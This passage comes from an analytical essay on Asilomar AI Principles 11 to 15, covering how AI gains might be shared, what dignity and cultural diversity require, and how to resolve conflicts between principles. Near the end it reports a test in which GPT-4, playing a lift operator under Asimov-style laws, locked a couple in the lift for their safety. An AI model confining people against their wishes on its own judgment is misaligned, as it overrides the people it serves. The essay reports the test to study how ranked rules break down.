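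Part of the decline in labour's share may come from how income is labelled. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, by the economist Jared Bernstein (writing as econjared), describes research by Zidar and Zwick on business owners who reported their earnings as profit instead of pay to reduce their taxes. Zidar and Zwick attribute about a third of the decline to this practice.

None of this rules out an effect of AI, which could plausibly occur even before software replaces anyone. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that spending on data centres is crowding out housing and factories. Data centres employ very few people for the money they cost, so the demand for labour falls and wages grow more slowly. To measure the size of this effect, economists would have to separate AI from everything else that affects the national totals.

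### Growth, taxes and ownership

There are at least three ways to share the prosperity, and supporters of each could cite Principle 15. The least demanding is to let the economy grow and prices fall. Roytburg reports that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Kevin Warsh, expect AI to make America richer and lower prices. If AI halved the price of everything, people on unchanged wages could buy twice as much without anyone having to give anything away, but lower prices would do little for people who had lost all their income.

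Companies also have to pass on their savings. Suppose a firm has 110 workers and AI lets each make 10% more, so that 100 can do the work. If the firm keeps its price and its sales stay the same, it can dismiss ten people and keep their wages. If it cuts the price and sells 10% more, it needs all 110, and if it sells more still, it will hire. Klinova and Korinek use a similar example to explain why AI that helps workers do their jobs can still put some of them out of work.

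Daco points out that a few companies captured the early gains from computers in the 1990s, before cheaper software spread and wages rose. This history is the best precedent for relying on growth to share prosperity, although Daco sees no guarantee that AI will follow the same timetable.

Governments can also tax the gains and pay them out. Bao (鲍) reports in *美国版“AI全民红利”？* that in 2026 Kim Yong-beom, a senior South Korean official, suggested a "citizen dividend" to share the excess profits from AI. OpenAI proposed safety-net programmes that respond quickly to upheaval, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026).

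The third way is to give the public a stake in the companies. OpenAI's paper also calls for a public wealth fund, which Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* describes as a way to broaden ownership as work loses value. On its website, in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026), the company presents its ideas as a way to "expand opportunity" and "share prosperity", two aims that Banavar's rewording would have separated.

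Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in June 2026 with a bill that would give the public half of the largest American AI companies, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Broadband Breakfast reports that companies with AI activities and annual receipts of at least $200 million would pay a one-time 50% tax in shares. If a company also has other businesses, the public would get a stake only in the AI part. Officials would therefore have to decide which parts of a company count as AI, which is easier than working out how much of the whole economy's growth AI caused.

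Sanders expects the fund to be worth about $7 trillion, pay out 5% a year and give every American more than $1,000 (Quartz, 2026). Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or slightly over $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million people. But those payments would leave little for the housing and other public needs that Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) also mentions. The plan also depends on the companies keeping their value after the government takes half their shares.

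Taxes and ownership can provide workers with the same income. In the country whose output doubled, a tax could take a third of the owners' 120 and give it to workers, or a fund could hold a third of all capital on the workers' behalf and pay them the profits. Either way, workers would get another 40, bringing their total to 120 and their share of output back to 60%. The official labour share would still be 40%, because it includes only pay. A country with a low labour share may therefore still be sharing its prosperity.

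Ownership adds control, which a tax does not. Anca Dragan, an AI researcher at Berkeley, asked Conn whether everyone or "a few select people" would control the automation. Under Sanders's bill, an independent commission of seven would use the fund's votes to resist corporate decisions that harm ordinary Americans. President Trump also liked the idea of making the public partners in AI companies, but his former AI adviser David Sacks warned that public ownership would bring the state and the companies too close together and could lead to social-credit surveillance, according to Bao.

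Bartosch and colleagues, the German scientists who also criticized Principles 12 to 14, argued that the broad sharing in Principle 15 "ultimately presupposes a different economic system". Because the text doesn't call for one, they concluded that the drafters probably didn't intend it. They expected automation to destroy millions more jobs than it created, mainly those of women and less-qualified workers.

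They are right that the principle contains no plan for such a change, but whether it needs one depends on how the principle is read. Ordinary market economies can raise living standards, and many already tax the rich to support the poor. The objection is stronger if the principle requires workers to keep their share of output even when machines do most of the work. Transfers or public ownership would then have to replace much of people's wages, and that could reasonably be called a different system.

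### One country or all of humanity

Principle 15 refers to "all of humanity", but the public funds and dividends proposed in 2026 are national. The mismatch is clearest in Sanders's *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, which argues that AI is built on "the collective knowledge of humanity", so its wealth "must benefit humanity". The direct payments, however, would go only to Americans. A Kenyan teacher whose essays helped to train a model would receive no dividend.

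If the fund divided the same $350 billion among everyone in the world, each person would get a little over $40 a year. An American would get almost $1,000 less, while someone living on $3 a day would gain about two weeks' income.

Sharing within one country can also miss the people who lose the most. If an American company's chatbot replaces a call centre in Manila, an American fund could own half the company without paying the former staff anything. The Philippine government could support them, but it can't easily tax the American company's profits. Kay Firth-Butterfield feared that AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries as well as the gaps within them. A supporter of a national fund could answer that a government is responsible for its own people first. That is a respectable view, but it leaves someone else to share the prosperity with the rest of humanity, and Principle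 15 doesn't identify anyone to do so.

### A narrower version for the United Nations

The conference's organiser, the Future of Life Institute, later closed one of these gaps in its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), a proposal to the United Nations. There, a single principle called "Shared benefit and prosperity" covers the subjects of Principles 14 and 15. The goal is AI that empowers as many people as possible, makes them better off socially and economically, and "decreases inequality".

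Higher living standards are not enough to satisfy the new version, because it also demands less inequality. In the country whose output doubled, workers got richer, but the owners' income grew six times as fast, so AI did not reduce the inequality between them. Someone who cares only about living standards could accept Principle 15 and reject the new version.

"Inequality" still needs a measure. Suppose AI raises a poor person's income from 10 to 18 and a rich person's from 100 to 150. Inequality has fallen if we measure it by the ratio of their incomes, which drops from 10 to about 8, but the difference between their incomes has grown from 90 to 132. AI could also help poor countries catch up with rich ones even as inequality grows within each one.

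The submission replaces Principle 15's "all of humanity" with "as many individuals as possible", so it no longer clearly requires that everyone benefit. But it focuses more on poor countries, calling for the UN to study ways of distributing AI's economic benefits to the developing world.

The Future of Life Institute suggests that AI companies should pay, through the Windfall Clause, under which they promise in advance to share their profits if these become extraordinarily large. The clause would bind only the companies that agree to it. It might also produce nothing if AI made thousands of companies somewhat richer but none extraordinarily rich. The Institute expected some companies to choose to share their profits, whereas Sanders's bill would compel the largest ones to do so.

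## Human values: dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity

Principle 11, the broadest of the five, calls for AI systems to be "compatible with ideals of human dignity, rights, freedoms, and cultural diversity". Principle 10 similarly requires highly autonomous systems to align with "human values". Neither principle lists the values or gives a rule for cases where a culture's customs conflict with a person's rights. "Freedoms" raises the same disputes as "liberty" in Principle 13, so the new difficulties are dignity and cultural diversity.

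### Compatible with ideals

An AI system can be compatible with an ideal without promoting it. A chess program, for example, is compatible with human dignity but does nothing to promote it. Suppose a company sells translation software for 60 languages, none of them Breton. The company has complied if the software only has to be compatible with cultural diversity, because Breton speakers can still use their language as before, but it has fallen short if the software has to promote cultural diversity.

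The phrase "compatible with" more naturally suggests the weaker duty, but even that can be demanding. If schools and councils in Brittany came to depend on software that couldn't handle Breton, and gave up the language as a result, the software would be reducing cultural diversity.

The word "ideals" can make Principle 11 stricter. A country's constitution might guarantee a free press while its police arrest reporters. Software that found reporters for the police would fit the country's practice but not its ideal. But ideals can also be worse than practice, and Principle 11 doesn't specify whose ideals count. For example, clerics might teach that wives must obey their husbands while most couples ignore them.

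Principle 10 doesn't mention ideals, so a system could satisfy it and still violate Principle 11. *PLURAL* (2026) describes a dataset that turns answers from international values surveys into material for aligning AI. If a respondent strongly agreed that men have more right to jobs than women, software generates text defending that view. A hiring assistant trained on such text could match an employer's values exactly and still be incompatible with an ideal of equal rights. The dataset's creators leave other researchers to decide how to handle controversial values.

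### Whose values

Patrick Lin, the philosopher who objected to the wording of Principle 14, told Gizmodo that people at Asilomar talked a lot about aligning AI with human values, but with "little discussion of what these human values are". Lin understood why technologists found the question uncomfortable, but warned that an AI perfectly aligned with the wrong values could be a terrible technology or even a weapon. His account is one attendee's recollection, but the list is consistent with it, since Principle 2 leaves the choice of values to future research.

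Kay Firth-Butterfield's only comment on Principle 10, in the Future of Life Institute's *Kay Firth-Butterfield Interview*, was "Yes!" Other supporters said more when Conn (2017) asked them about it in *How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?* Stefano Ermon, a computer scientist at Stanford, expected people from different cultures and economic backgrounds to have very different opinions about what human values are. Roman Yampolskiy added that even the values people agree on change over time. Stuart Russell, who helped pioneer value alignment, thought people implicitly share many values. All three could be right. For example, nearly everyone would want a household robot to avoid scalding a baby, but people would disagree about whether it should serve wine to a sixteen-year-old.

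In the Future of Life Institute's *Francesca Rossi Interview* (2017), Rossi wanted people who work with an AI system to be sure that its values are "aligned to that person". Taken literally, this could give a landlord who dislikes foreigners an assistant that quietly turns them away. Rossi probably didn't intend that, because she also wanted people to write down values or principles for every job and task, though somebody would still have to choose them.

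Two supporters wanted to change other words in Principle 10. Yoshua Bengio thought "assured" was too strong, because machines may be unable to learn some of what is innate in people, and he preferred a promise to do our best. Toby Walsh would have deleted "highly" so that the principle covered every autonomous system. His change would settle whether a car that hands back control in heavy rain is autonomous enough to be covered, but it would not clarify "human values".

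Principle 23 contains a similar phrase, "widely shared ethical ideals", and two participants suggested different ways to make it usable. John Havens asked "whose ideals?" and told Conn that established human rights criteria make the discussion much easier because people can point to actual United Nations rules. The philosopher Susan Schneider wanted values that people agree on, but warned in Conn's *Susan Schneider Interview* (2017) that adding too much content brings in values that differ between cultures and religions. Human rights treaties have a great deal of content, so relying on them may bring in such values too.

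### Two uses of dignity

People use the word "dignity" to defend opposite conclusions, even though it seems to name a value everyone shares. In *Human Dignity in Bioethics and Biolaw*, Beyleveld and Brownsword (2001) distinguish dignity as empowerment from dignity as constraint. Dignity as empowerment gives people rights, so others should respect their decisions. Dignity as constraint limits what people may choose, even for themselves, because everyone has a duty to protect human worth. Beyleveld and Brownsword mainly favour empowerment, though they base it on people's vulnerability as agents rather than on autonomy alone.

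Both sides in a French case appealed to dignity. Manuel Wackenheim, who had dwarfism, earned a living by letting people throw him for entertainment. The authorities banned the shows to protect human dignity. Wackenheim replied that dignity meant having a job, and took the case to the United Nations, where he lost.

Suppose that Claire, a French patient with advanced motor neurone disease, can no longer write and depends on her hospital's AI assistant for all her letters. She asks it to help her request assisted dying. If dignity means respecting her choice, the assistant should explain the conditions and draft the request, and refusing would violate Principle 11. If dignity limits what she may choose, helping would violate the principle, and the assistant should direct her to palliative care instead. People on both sides might accept an assistant that only explained the law. But Wittrock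 (2025), in *A human right to assisted dying?*, notes a concern that people may come to present assisted dying as merely one option among others, and even a neutral explanation could present it that way.

A developer might try to settle what dignity means by following local usage, but this differs between countries. Horn and Kerasidou (2016), in *The Concept of Dignity and Its Use in End-of-Life Debates*, found that people in England mostly understand dignity as respect for individual autonomy, while in France it usually means respect for humanity as a whole. English law, for instance, made advance refusals of treatment binding, whereas French law at the time required doctors to do everything possible to persuade patients who refused life-saving treatment to accept it.

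France legalised assisted dying before England, the reverse of what that evidence would lead us to expect. The French National Assembly approved it in July 2026 by 291 votes to 241, after a bill for England and Wales had run out of time that spring, as Corbet and Petrequin (2026) report in *France’s National Assembly gives final approval to assisted-dying bill*. The French act became law in August, according to RTL's *L'aide à mourir entre officiellement dans le droit français* (2026). A country's usual idea of dignity evidently doesn't determine its laws, so the developer can't just look up what dignity means in France.

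French politicians also disagreed about what dignity required. Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi* (2026) reports that President Macron welcomed the vote on a question that touches "life, suffering and dignity". His prime minister asked the Constitutional Council to check the law, and LCP's *Aide à mourir* puts human dignity first among the sensitive points. According to RTL's *Une forme d'assistance au suicide sous conditions* (2026), the Council upheld the whole law with some reservations.

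The law combines the two ideas. Patients make the request, but they must be adults with a serious, incurable and advanced illness, and their suffering must resist treatment or be unbearable to them. A doctor decides after consulting a panel, and the patient then has at least two days to reflect before confirming. People who think dignity is only about choice would object to many of these conditions, while those who think it forbids helping people to die would object to the whole law.

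The bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity a "useless concept" because it is either hopelessly vague or just another name for autonomy. A more precise version of Principle 11 could therefore replace "dignity" with "autonomy", and the assistant should then help Claire. But supporters who see dignity as a constraint could no longer accept the principle.

This replacement would also lose one use of dignity altogether. *Medical Assistance in Dying*, a review of Canadian news coverage, found that about half the articles it examined invoked dignity in discussing what people need to live decently. On this view, an assistant that drafts Claire's request in five minutes but can't help her get a carer may be failing to uphold her dignity, even if she freely chose to make the request.

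There is little evidence about how AI systems respond when people ask about assisted dying. *Decoding the Mind of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a test of two older models on whether the law should punish assisted suicide. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash both scored +1 in Japanese, towards punishment, but between −0.7 and −1 in English, Spanish and French. The scores don't simply match the law, because assisting a suicide is a crime in England as well as in Japan. Claire might have got a different answer by asking in another language.

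### Rights against cultural diversity

Principle 11 puts rights and cultural diversity side by side, although some cultures restrict what others regard as rights. There are at least three ways to read the combination:

- **Rights limit diversity.** AI should respect different customs unless they violate universal rights. UNESCO's 2001 declaration on cultural diversity takes this position and forbids anyone to use diversity as an excuse for infringing human rights.
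- **Diversity shapes what rights mean.** Everyone has the same rights, but communities may interpret them differently. The European Court of Human Rights allows countries a "margin of appreciation", some room to apply rights in their own way. In 2014 it accepted France's ban on face coverings in public, which many other European countries didn't have.
- **Each community sets its own values.** There is no universal standard, so AI should follow the values of the place where people use it.

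Suppose a company wants to offer an AI assistant in a country whose government sets three conditions. The assistant must delete insults to the president from anything people write with it, hide information about converting from the state religion, and hold a married woman's job application until her husband approves. The table shows whether the company could accept each condition and still comply with Principle 11.

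| Condition | Rights limit diversity | Diversity shapes rights | Each community sets its values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete insults to the president | No | Perhaps, if people can still criticise the president's policies | Yes |
| Hide information about conversion | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Wait for the husband's approval | No | Probably not | Yes |

If cultural diversity can shape how a community interprets rights, the community may decide where criticism becomes insult. Democracies also draw that line in different places. It is much harder to call a husband's veto over his wife's choice of work an interpretation of her right to choose, because the veto leaves her almost none of that right.

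The answers in the last column depend on the government speaking for the community, but the woman who wants the job and the man who wants to convert belong to that community too. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that governing a territory doesn't by itself give anyone the right to decide how AI is used there. Gabriel would build in some constraints against oppressive practices, even practices that most people in a society support.

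Local rules can also change quickly. In early 2019, Apple and Google faced criticism for distributing Absher, a Saudi government app that let men stop female relatives from travelling abroad. That August, Saudi Arabia gave women aged 21 and over the right to travel without a guardian's permission. Absher was not AI, but a company that had built the old rule into an AI system as a Saudi value could soon have been enforcing something the state had abandoned.

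AI systems also apply one country's rules to users in other countries. China's 2023 regulations require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek's assistant refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown even with users abroad. Someone who thinks each community should set its own values might accept this refusal within China, but should object when it extends to users elsewhere.

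Insisting on universal rights also has a drawback. If the company rejects the government's conditions and stays out of the country, it avoids taking part in censorship, but the woman loses an assistant that could have explained a contract or taught her accounting. If only compatibility matters, staying out is the safest choice. A company that wants to promote her freedom might do more good by operating there, though it would then be enforcing her husband's veto.

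### How far values differ

A well-known study of moral disagreement about AI is the Moral Machine, an online game that Edmond Awad, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2018. Players saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed and decided whom it should kill. They made almost 40 million decisions in 233 countries and territories. Most players preferred to spare people rather than animals, larger groups rather than smaller ones, and the young rather than the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mainly Asian countries.

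The Moral Machine's players were volunteers, many of them young, educated men, so they didn't represent their countries. They also couldn't tell the car to treat everyone equally. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added that option in a later study, most people chose it. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out choosing victims by age. Even a perfect survey in which everyone wanted to spare the young wouldn't show that the commission was wrong, because the whole population could be mistaken. Gabriel, citing the Moral Machine, argues that this problem applies to learning from people's choices in general, because facts about what people believe can't by themselves show what they ought to believe.

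In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 ordinary requests to a chatbot and picked one of four answers to each. Some answers expressed traditional values, some expressed secular values, and some put security ahead of self-expression. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot might comfort a person struggling with a loss by appealing to faith or by reminding them that healing takes time.

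In all five countries, participants' average preferences clustered around balanced answers, but substantial numbers leaned clearly in each direction. This is a problem for anyone who wants each community to set its own values, because an assistant that always gave the typical Indian or American answer would suit many Indians or Americans poorly.

The researchers also gave the requests to 21 language models. Nearly all the models' English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of participants' preferences. Each model alone might be compatible with cultural diversity, since a religious user can ignore one secular chatbot, but that user has no alternative if every chatbot is secular. Principle 11 therefore has the same ambiguity as Principle 14, because it can apply to each AI system or to all of them together.

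This uniformity is partly a default that prompting can change. When the researchers asked a model for four answers that represented diverse values, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. That makes it easier to offer people a choice, but someone must still decide which values to include, since few people would want one of the four answers to defend beating children.

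People also disagree about whether AI should adapt to them at all. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) reports that 57% of American medical respondents wanted AI's medical answers adapted across languages rather than kept the same, compared with 47% of Spanish and 35% of German respondents. When researchers told models to answer as professionals from the three countries, the responses didn't reproduce this difference, so developers can't discover such disagreements just by asking a model to take on these roles.

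Developers may not know how much their systems already vary between languages, which can happen without anyone choosing it. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested 11 models on 14 political topics in 16 languages. In every language, the models hedged more when they argued against a position than when they argued for it. The imbalance in English and German was about 1.6 times the average. These figures describe the models' behaviour, not the values of English or German speakers.

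### Fair ways to choose

Gabriel responds to this disagreement by rejecting the search for the one true moral theory to program into AI. Even if somebody found it, they couldn't convince everyone by evidence and reason alone, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reasonably disagreed. Gabriel therefore argues that the main task is to find fair ways of choosing principles, and discusses three.

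One approach is to look for principles that people already support for different reasons. Human rights are the best candidate, because African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thinkers have all found grounds for them. But agreement is broadest on rights not to suffer harm, which give AI designers little guidance about what to aim for. Rights to goods and services would give more guidance, but fewer people support them. Human rights also wouldn't settle Claire's case, because supporters of assisted dying appeal to her autonomy, while opponents appeal to the right to life.

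Another approach is Rawls's test of what people would choose without knowing who they would be. They might turn out to be Claire, or a patient whose family is pressing her to die. Gabriel expects people in this position to want safe AI and, more tentatively, human control over it. They would probably also want safeguards against pressure, but they could still disagree about how many patients like Claire to turn away to protect those being pressured.

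People could also vote. Suppose three groups of equal size vote on whether Claire's assistant should draft her request, only explain the law or refuse to discuss the subject:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Draft | Explain | Refuse |
| Group B | Explain | Refuse | Draft |
| Group C | Refuse | Draft | Explain |

Group C would prefer the assistant to refuse, but thinks the worst outcome is for it to explain the law and then leave Claire to cope alone. Two groups prefer drafting to explaining, two prefer explaining to refusing, and two prefer refusing to drafting. So whatever the assistant does, a majority would prefer something else. Voters would need another rule to break the deadlock, and they could disagree about that rule too.

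They would also have to agree on who votes. For a global AI system, one vote per person would give India about twenty times as many votes as France, while one vote per country would give them the same number. Gabriel acknowledges that such questions could lead to a regress and thinks no voting system will be perfect. This weakens the hope that fair procedures can avoid disputes about values. Still, people often accept losing a vote they consider fair, while they rarely accept values that a company simply announces.

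Even a fair vote leaves much to interpretation. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that general principles rarely determine how to handle a particular case. Razeghi cites studies of the human judgements that developers use to train AI, in which the principles often conflicted or favoured neither answer. The French parliament voted on assisted dying, but Claire's assistant would still have to decide how to respond if she said one day that her suffering was unbearable and the next day that she wanted to see her granddaughter's wedding.

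## When the principles conflict with one another

Even if every word in Principles 11 to 15 had one exact meaning, following one principle would sometimes mean breaking another. The Future of Life Institute's text has no order of priority for these cases. The numbering can't be a ranking, because research funding is number 2 and safety is number 6. Principle 13 might rank above its neighbours because it uses "must" where they use "should", but that wouldn't settle a conflict between Principles 12 and 14.

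### A cancer model and the patients who decline

In a hypothetical country of two million people, the health service is about to train an AI model to find a certain cancer on scans. It can use all patients' records or only those of patients who consent. The country has 1,000 cases of the cancer a year, 100 of them in a minority of 200,000 people. Three-quarters of the minority decline to consent because an earlier government passed health records to the immigration police. Nearly everyone else consents. Either way, the service will use the model to screen everybody.

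| | Trained on all records | Trained with consent only |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found in the majority | 810 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
| Cancers found in the minority | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Total found | 900 | 870 |

The second model has few of the minority's scans to learn from, so it reads them less accurately. It misses 30 more cancers a year, all in the minority, including some in people who let the service use their records. If the cancer is equally common among those who consented and those who declined, seven or eight of the 30 will be in people who consented.

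We can remove the ambiguity from this case by giving each principle one exact meaning. If Principle 12 means that people may veto any use of their medical records, including training, then the service may use only the records of those who consent. If Principle 13 means that using someone's records without their consent or a court's approval unreasonably curtails liberty, the result is the same.

If Principle 14 means that the service should find cancer in as many patients as possible, the service has to use all the records, because that finds cancer in 30 more patients. Principle 15 is about money and gives no reason to choose one model over the other. With either model, the service could share the prosperity by licensing the model abroad and spending the income on hospitals across the country.

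The ideals in Principle 11 conflict with one another. If dignity means respecting people's choices, the service must leave out the records of those who declined. But if rights include an equal standard of medical care, the service can't use a model that finds 90% of cancers in one group and 60% in another. "Cultural diversity" could support either side, since it is a reason both to respect the minority's distrust and to avoid giving them worse care.

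The service therefore can't comply with both Principle 12 and Principle 14, even though every word is clear. Other precise definitions would avoid the conflict. If "control" meant only a right to see and correct records, Principle 12 would let the service use all the records. But 150,000 people would still object, and by choosing that definition the drafters would have decided against them in advance.

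### Conflicts that more work could remove

Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, discuss the Asilomar list among others and argue that the field should study conflicts between principles directly. They call a conflict between important values a "tension" when gaining one appears to require giving up the other. Some tensions are strict trade-offs, where more of one value always means less of the other. Others are practical and exist only because of current technology or institutions.

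The Nuffield Foundation's *Ethical and Societal Implications of Data and AI* treats unclear concepts and neglected tensions as two separate gaps in existing work on AI principles. The cancer case shows why they should be separate, since the principles still conflicted after we had settled what their terms meant.

Whittlestone and colleagues list four tensions that they expect to be central. Two of these are between using data to improve services and respecting people's privacy and autonomy, and between making predictions more accurate and treating people equally. The second arises because an algorithm can be more accurate overall and still do badly for groups with too little representative data. In the cancer case, the model trained on all records is more accurate overall and also treats the two groups alike, so accuracy and equal treatment both conflict with privacy.

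Their real example is the Royal Free hospital trust in London, which gave Google DeepMind about 1.6 million patients' records for work on detecting acute kidney injury early. In 2017 the UK's data protection regulator found that the trust had broken the law, partly because it hadn't properly told patients. The regulator didn't accept that innovation has to erode people's privacy rights. That was fair in this case, because telling patients would not have made the kidney test any worse. In the invented country, though, telling patients leads many of them to decline.

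Still, part of that conflict may be practical. The government could ban the police from using health records, and the service could take two years to regain the minority's trust. If enough people then consented, the model might find 90% of cancers in both groups without overriding anyone. But during those two years the service would have missed 60 cancers that it could have found with all the records. Whittlestone and colleagues recognise this drawback, and describe the choice between using a technology now and waiting for a better solution as a separate tension. Even after the wait, the conflict would remain over the records of people who would refuse consent whatever the safeguards.

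### Rules and principles

In *The Model of Rules*, the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967) explained why a conflict like this needn't mean that one of the principles is wrong. He distinguished principles from rules, which apply completely or not at all. If the law requires three witnesses for a will, a will with two is invalid. When two rules conflict, one of them must be invalid or have an exception.

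A principle has weight. Dworkin's example is the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. In 1889 a New York court relied on it to stop a man inheriting from the grandfather he had murdered, although the will was valid. Yet the law sometimes lets people profit from a wrong. Someone who trespasses across a field for long enough, for example, can gain a right to cross it. Other considerations outweigh the principle in that case, but it is still a principle and may decide the next one.

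Principles 12 and 14 make more sense as principles of this kind than as rules. If Principle 12 were a rule, the health service would have to stop as soon as one patient refused, and Principle 14 would need an exception. If both are principles, either can give way without becoming invalid, and the one that gives way still imposes some obligations. A service that used all the records would still owe an explanation to the people who declined, and probably a guarantee that nobody would use their records for anything else.

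Principle 13 looks more like a rule because of its "must not". But Dworkin pointed out that a word such as "unreasonable" makes a rule work much like a principle. An American statute outlawed every contract in restraint of trade, but the Supreme Court took it to mean only unreasonable restraints, so judges had to weigh other considerations before they could apply it. "Unreasonably" has the same effect in Principle 13, so the stronger verb gives people less certainty than they might expect. Our exact definition of "unreasonably", which used consent or a court's approval, turned the principle back into a rule.

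Dworkin doesn't provide the weights, though. Knowing that both principles have weight doesn't tell the health service which one should win.

### Ranking and weighing

A drafter could rank the principles in a fixed order. Dworkin's essay also distinguishes principles in a narrower sense, which are requirements of justice or fairness, from policies, which set goals for society. He later argued that rights normally take priority over such goals. On that approach, Principle 12 would outrank Principle 14, and the service would need consent. But the minority could also claim a right to equal medical treatment, and ranking rights above goals doesn't settle a conflict between two rights.

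A ranking is easy to apply when it gives an answer, and people can know that answer in advance. But it doesn't account for the size of the gains and losses. If Principle 12 ranked first, the service would have to respect every refusal, even if the resulting model found only 10 of the minority's 100 cancers. If Principle 14 ranked first, the service could override 150,000 refusals to find one more cancer.

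Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics rank preventing harm to humans above obeying them. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the language model GPT-4 was given these laws and played a lift operator during a deadly epidemic. When a couple who seemed unaware of the lockdown asked for the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their safety. It later released them on the grounds that keeping them there could now do more harm than good. The ranking put safety first, as intended, but did not settle how much confinement counts as harm.

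The health service could instead weigh the principles in each case. A model trained on all the records would find 30 more cancers in the first year, but the service would have to override 150,000 refusals, or 5,000 for each cancer. If the service trains the model once and uses it for ten years, the figure falls to 500. Neither figure shows how many refusals it is acceptable to override to find one cancer. Whittlestone and colleagues accept that cost-benefit analysis can help, but warn that values are hard to quantify and that numbers often hide value judgements. Here, the figure changes tenfold depending on whether the service counts one year or ten, and that choice would be easy to overlook.

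The philosopher Henry Richardson objected that weighing values is too subjective to help people solve moral problems together. DeMarco and Ford (2006) defend weighing in *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation*. They distinguish intuitive balancing, where people just feel that one value matters more, from deliberative balancing, where they have to give reasons. If parents refuse a safe and easy treatment that would save their child's life, doctors can explain why the child's life outweighs the parents' authority. They can also explain what would change their minds, such as a much smaller benefit or a more painful treatment.

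That answers part of Richardson's objection. Two officials at the health service could at least see where they disagree. One might think 30 cancers a year justify overriding the refusals, while the other might require 300. They may have no further reasons to offer each other.

### Specifying the principles

In his 1990 article "Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems", Richardson proposes making the principles more specific until they no longer conflict in the case at hand. Each new principle covers fewer actions than the original, and anything that fulfils the new one must also fulfil the original.

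This second condition is stricter than it looks. The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress offered "follow a patient's advance directive" as a more specific form of respecting autonomy, provided the directive is clear and relevant. Richardson disagreed, because a patient might change their mind before losing the ability to decide and never update the document. A doctor who followed the directive would then satisfy the new rule without respecting the patient's autonomy.

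Principle 12 could become a right to veto any use of one's medical records except when the public health service trains AI on them to detect disease. This version passes Richardson's test, because anyone who honours a patient's veto against an insurer also honours the original right. It also removes the conflict with Principle 14, because the service can train on all the records.

The EU has done something similar in its 2025 regulation on the European Health Data Space. People will be able to opt out of having their health records used for research, including AI training. But member states may override the opt-out for certain public purposes if there is no other effective way to get the data.

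DeMarco and Ford object that specification hides the conflict. The service's new rule has an exception for detecting disease but none for insurers, presumably because somebody weighed the values and decided that finding cancers outweighs a refusal and pricing insurance does not. The finished rule doesn't include their reasons. If the minority's trust later recovered and the exception helped to find only one extra cancer a year, the rule would still allow it. DeMarco and Ford also doubt that anyone could write, agree on and use a rulebook long enough to cover medicine. The objection goes further if morality can't be fully written down as rules. Furlan examines what that thesis would mean for this method in *Principlism, Uncodifiability and the Problem of Specification*.

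These are good objections to relying on the rule alone. They are weaker if the service publishes its reasons with the rule and reviews both every few years.

### Letting a procedure decide

The service could also let a vote, a citizens' panel or a regulator decide. Whittlestone and colleagues think settling strict trade-offs has to be a political process, with extensive public engagement so that many different people can make their case.

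In the cancer case, the outcome of a vote depends heavily on who takes part. In a national vote, the majority would decide, but most voters would have no medical stake in the question, because the service will find 810 of the majority's 900 cancers whatever the result. If only the minority voted, the 150,000 who declined could outvote the 50,000 who consented, and some of those 50,000 would then die of cancers that the other model would have found. To choose between these electorates, the service needs a view about whether the question is mainly one of public health or of each person's control over their records, which is what it hoped the vote would settle.

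A procedure can also produce new conflicts. In a project described by He and colleagues, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The participants submitted over 1,100 statements. One wanted AI to accept people of all races, ages, religions and sexual orientations, while another opposed training it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The developers filtered out many such clashes, but He and colleagues found that several conflicting principles remained. The filtering also meant that the developers shared in decisions that would otherwise have been the public's alone.

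### Experiments on principles for AI models

Developers now write principles in ordinary language and train their AI models to follow them. These principles resemble the Asilomar principles in form, and researchers can test them on thousands of cases.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often such principles conflict. They used two public collections of paired chatbot answers in which people had marked the better answer. Taking 21 principles one at a time, GPT-4o then judged which answer each principle favoured, if either. In 15–20% of the pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers.

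That percentage can't be applied to the Asilomar list. Many pairs of chatbot answers differ too little for most principles to matter, whereas a government or company usually consults a list of principles when a decision is already difficult.

When principles conflicted in one collection, the people who marked the answers sided most often with those against conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and least often with those in favour of being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. But no principle won or lost every time, so the markers didn't follow a fixed ranking, at least as a group. They may have weighed each case, or different people may have had different rankings.

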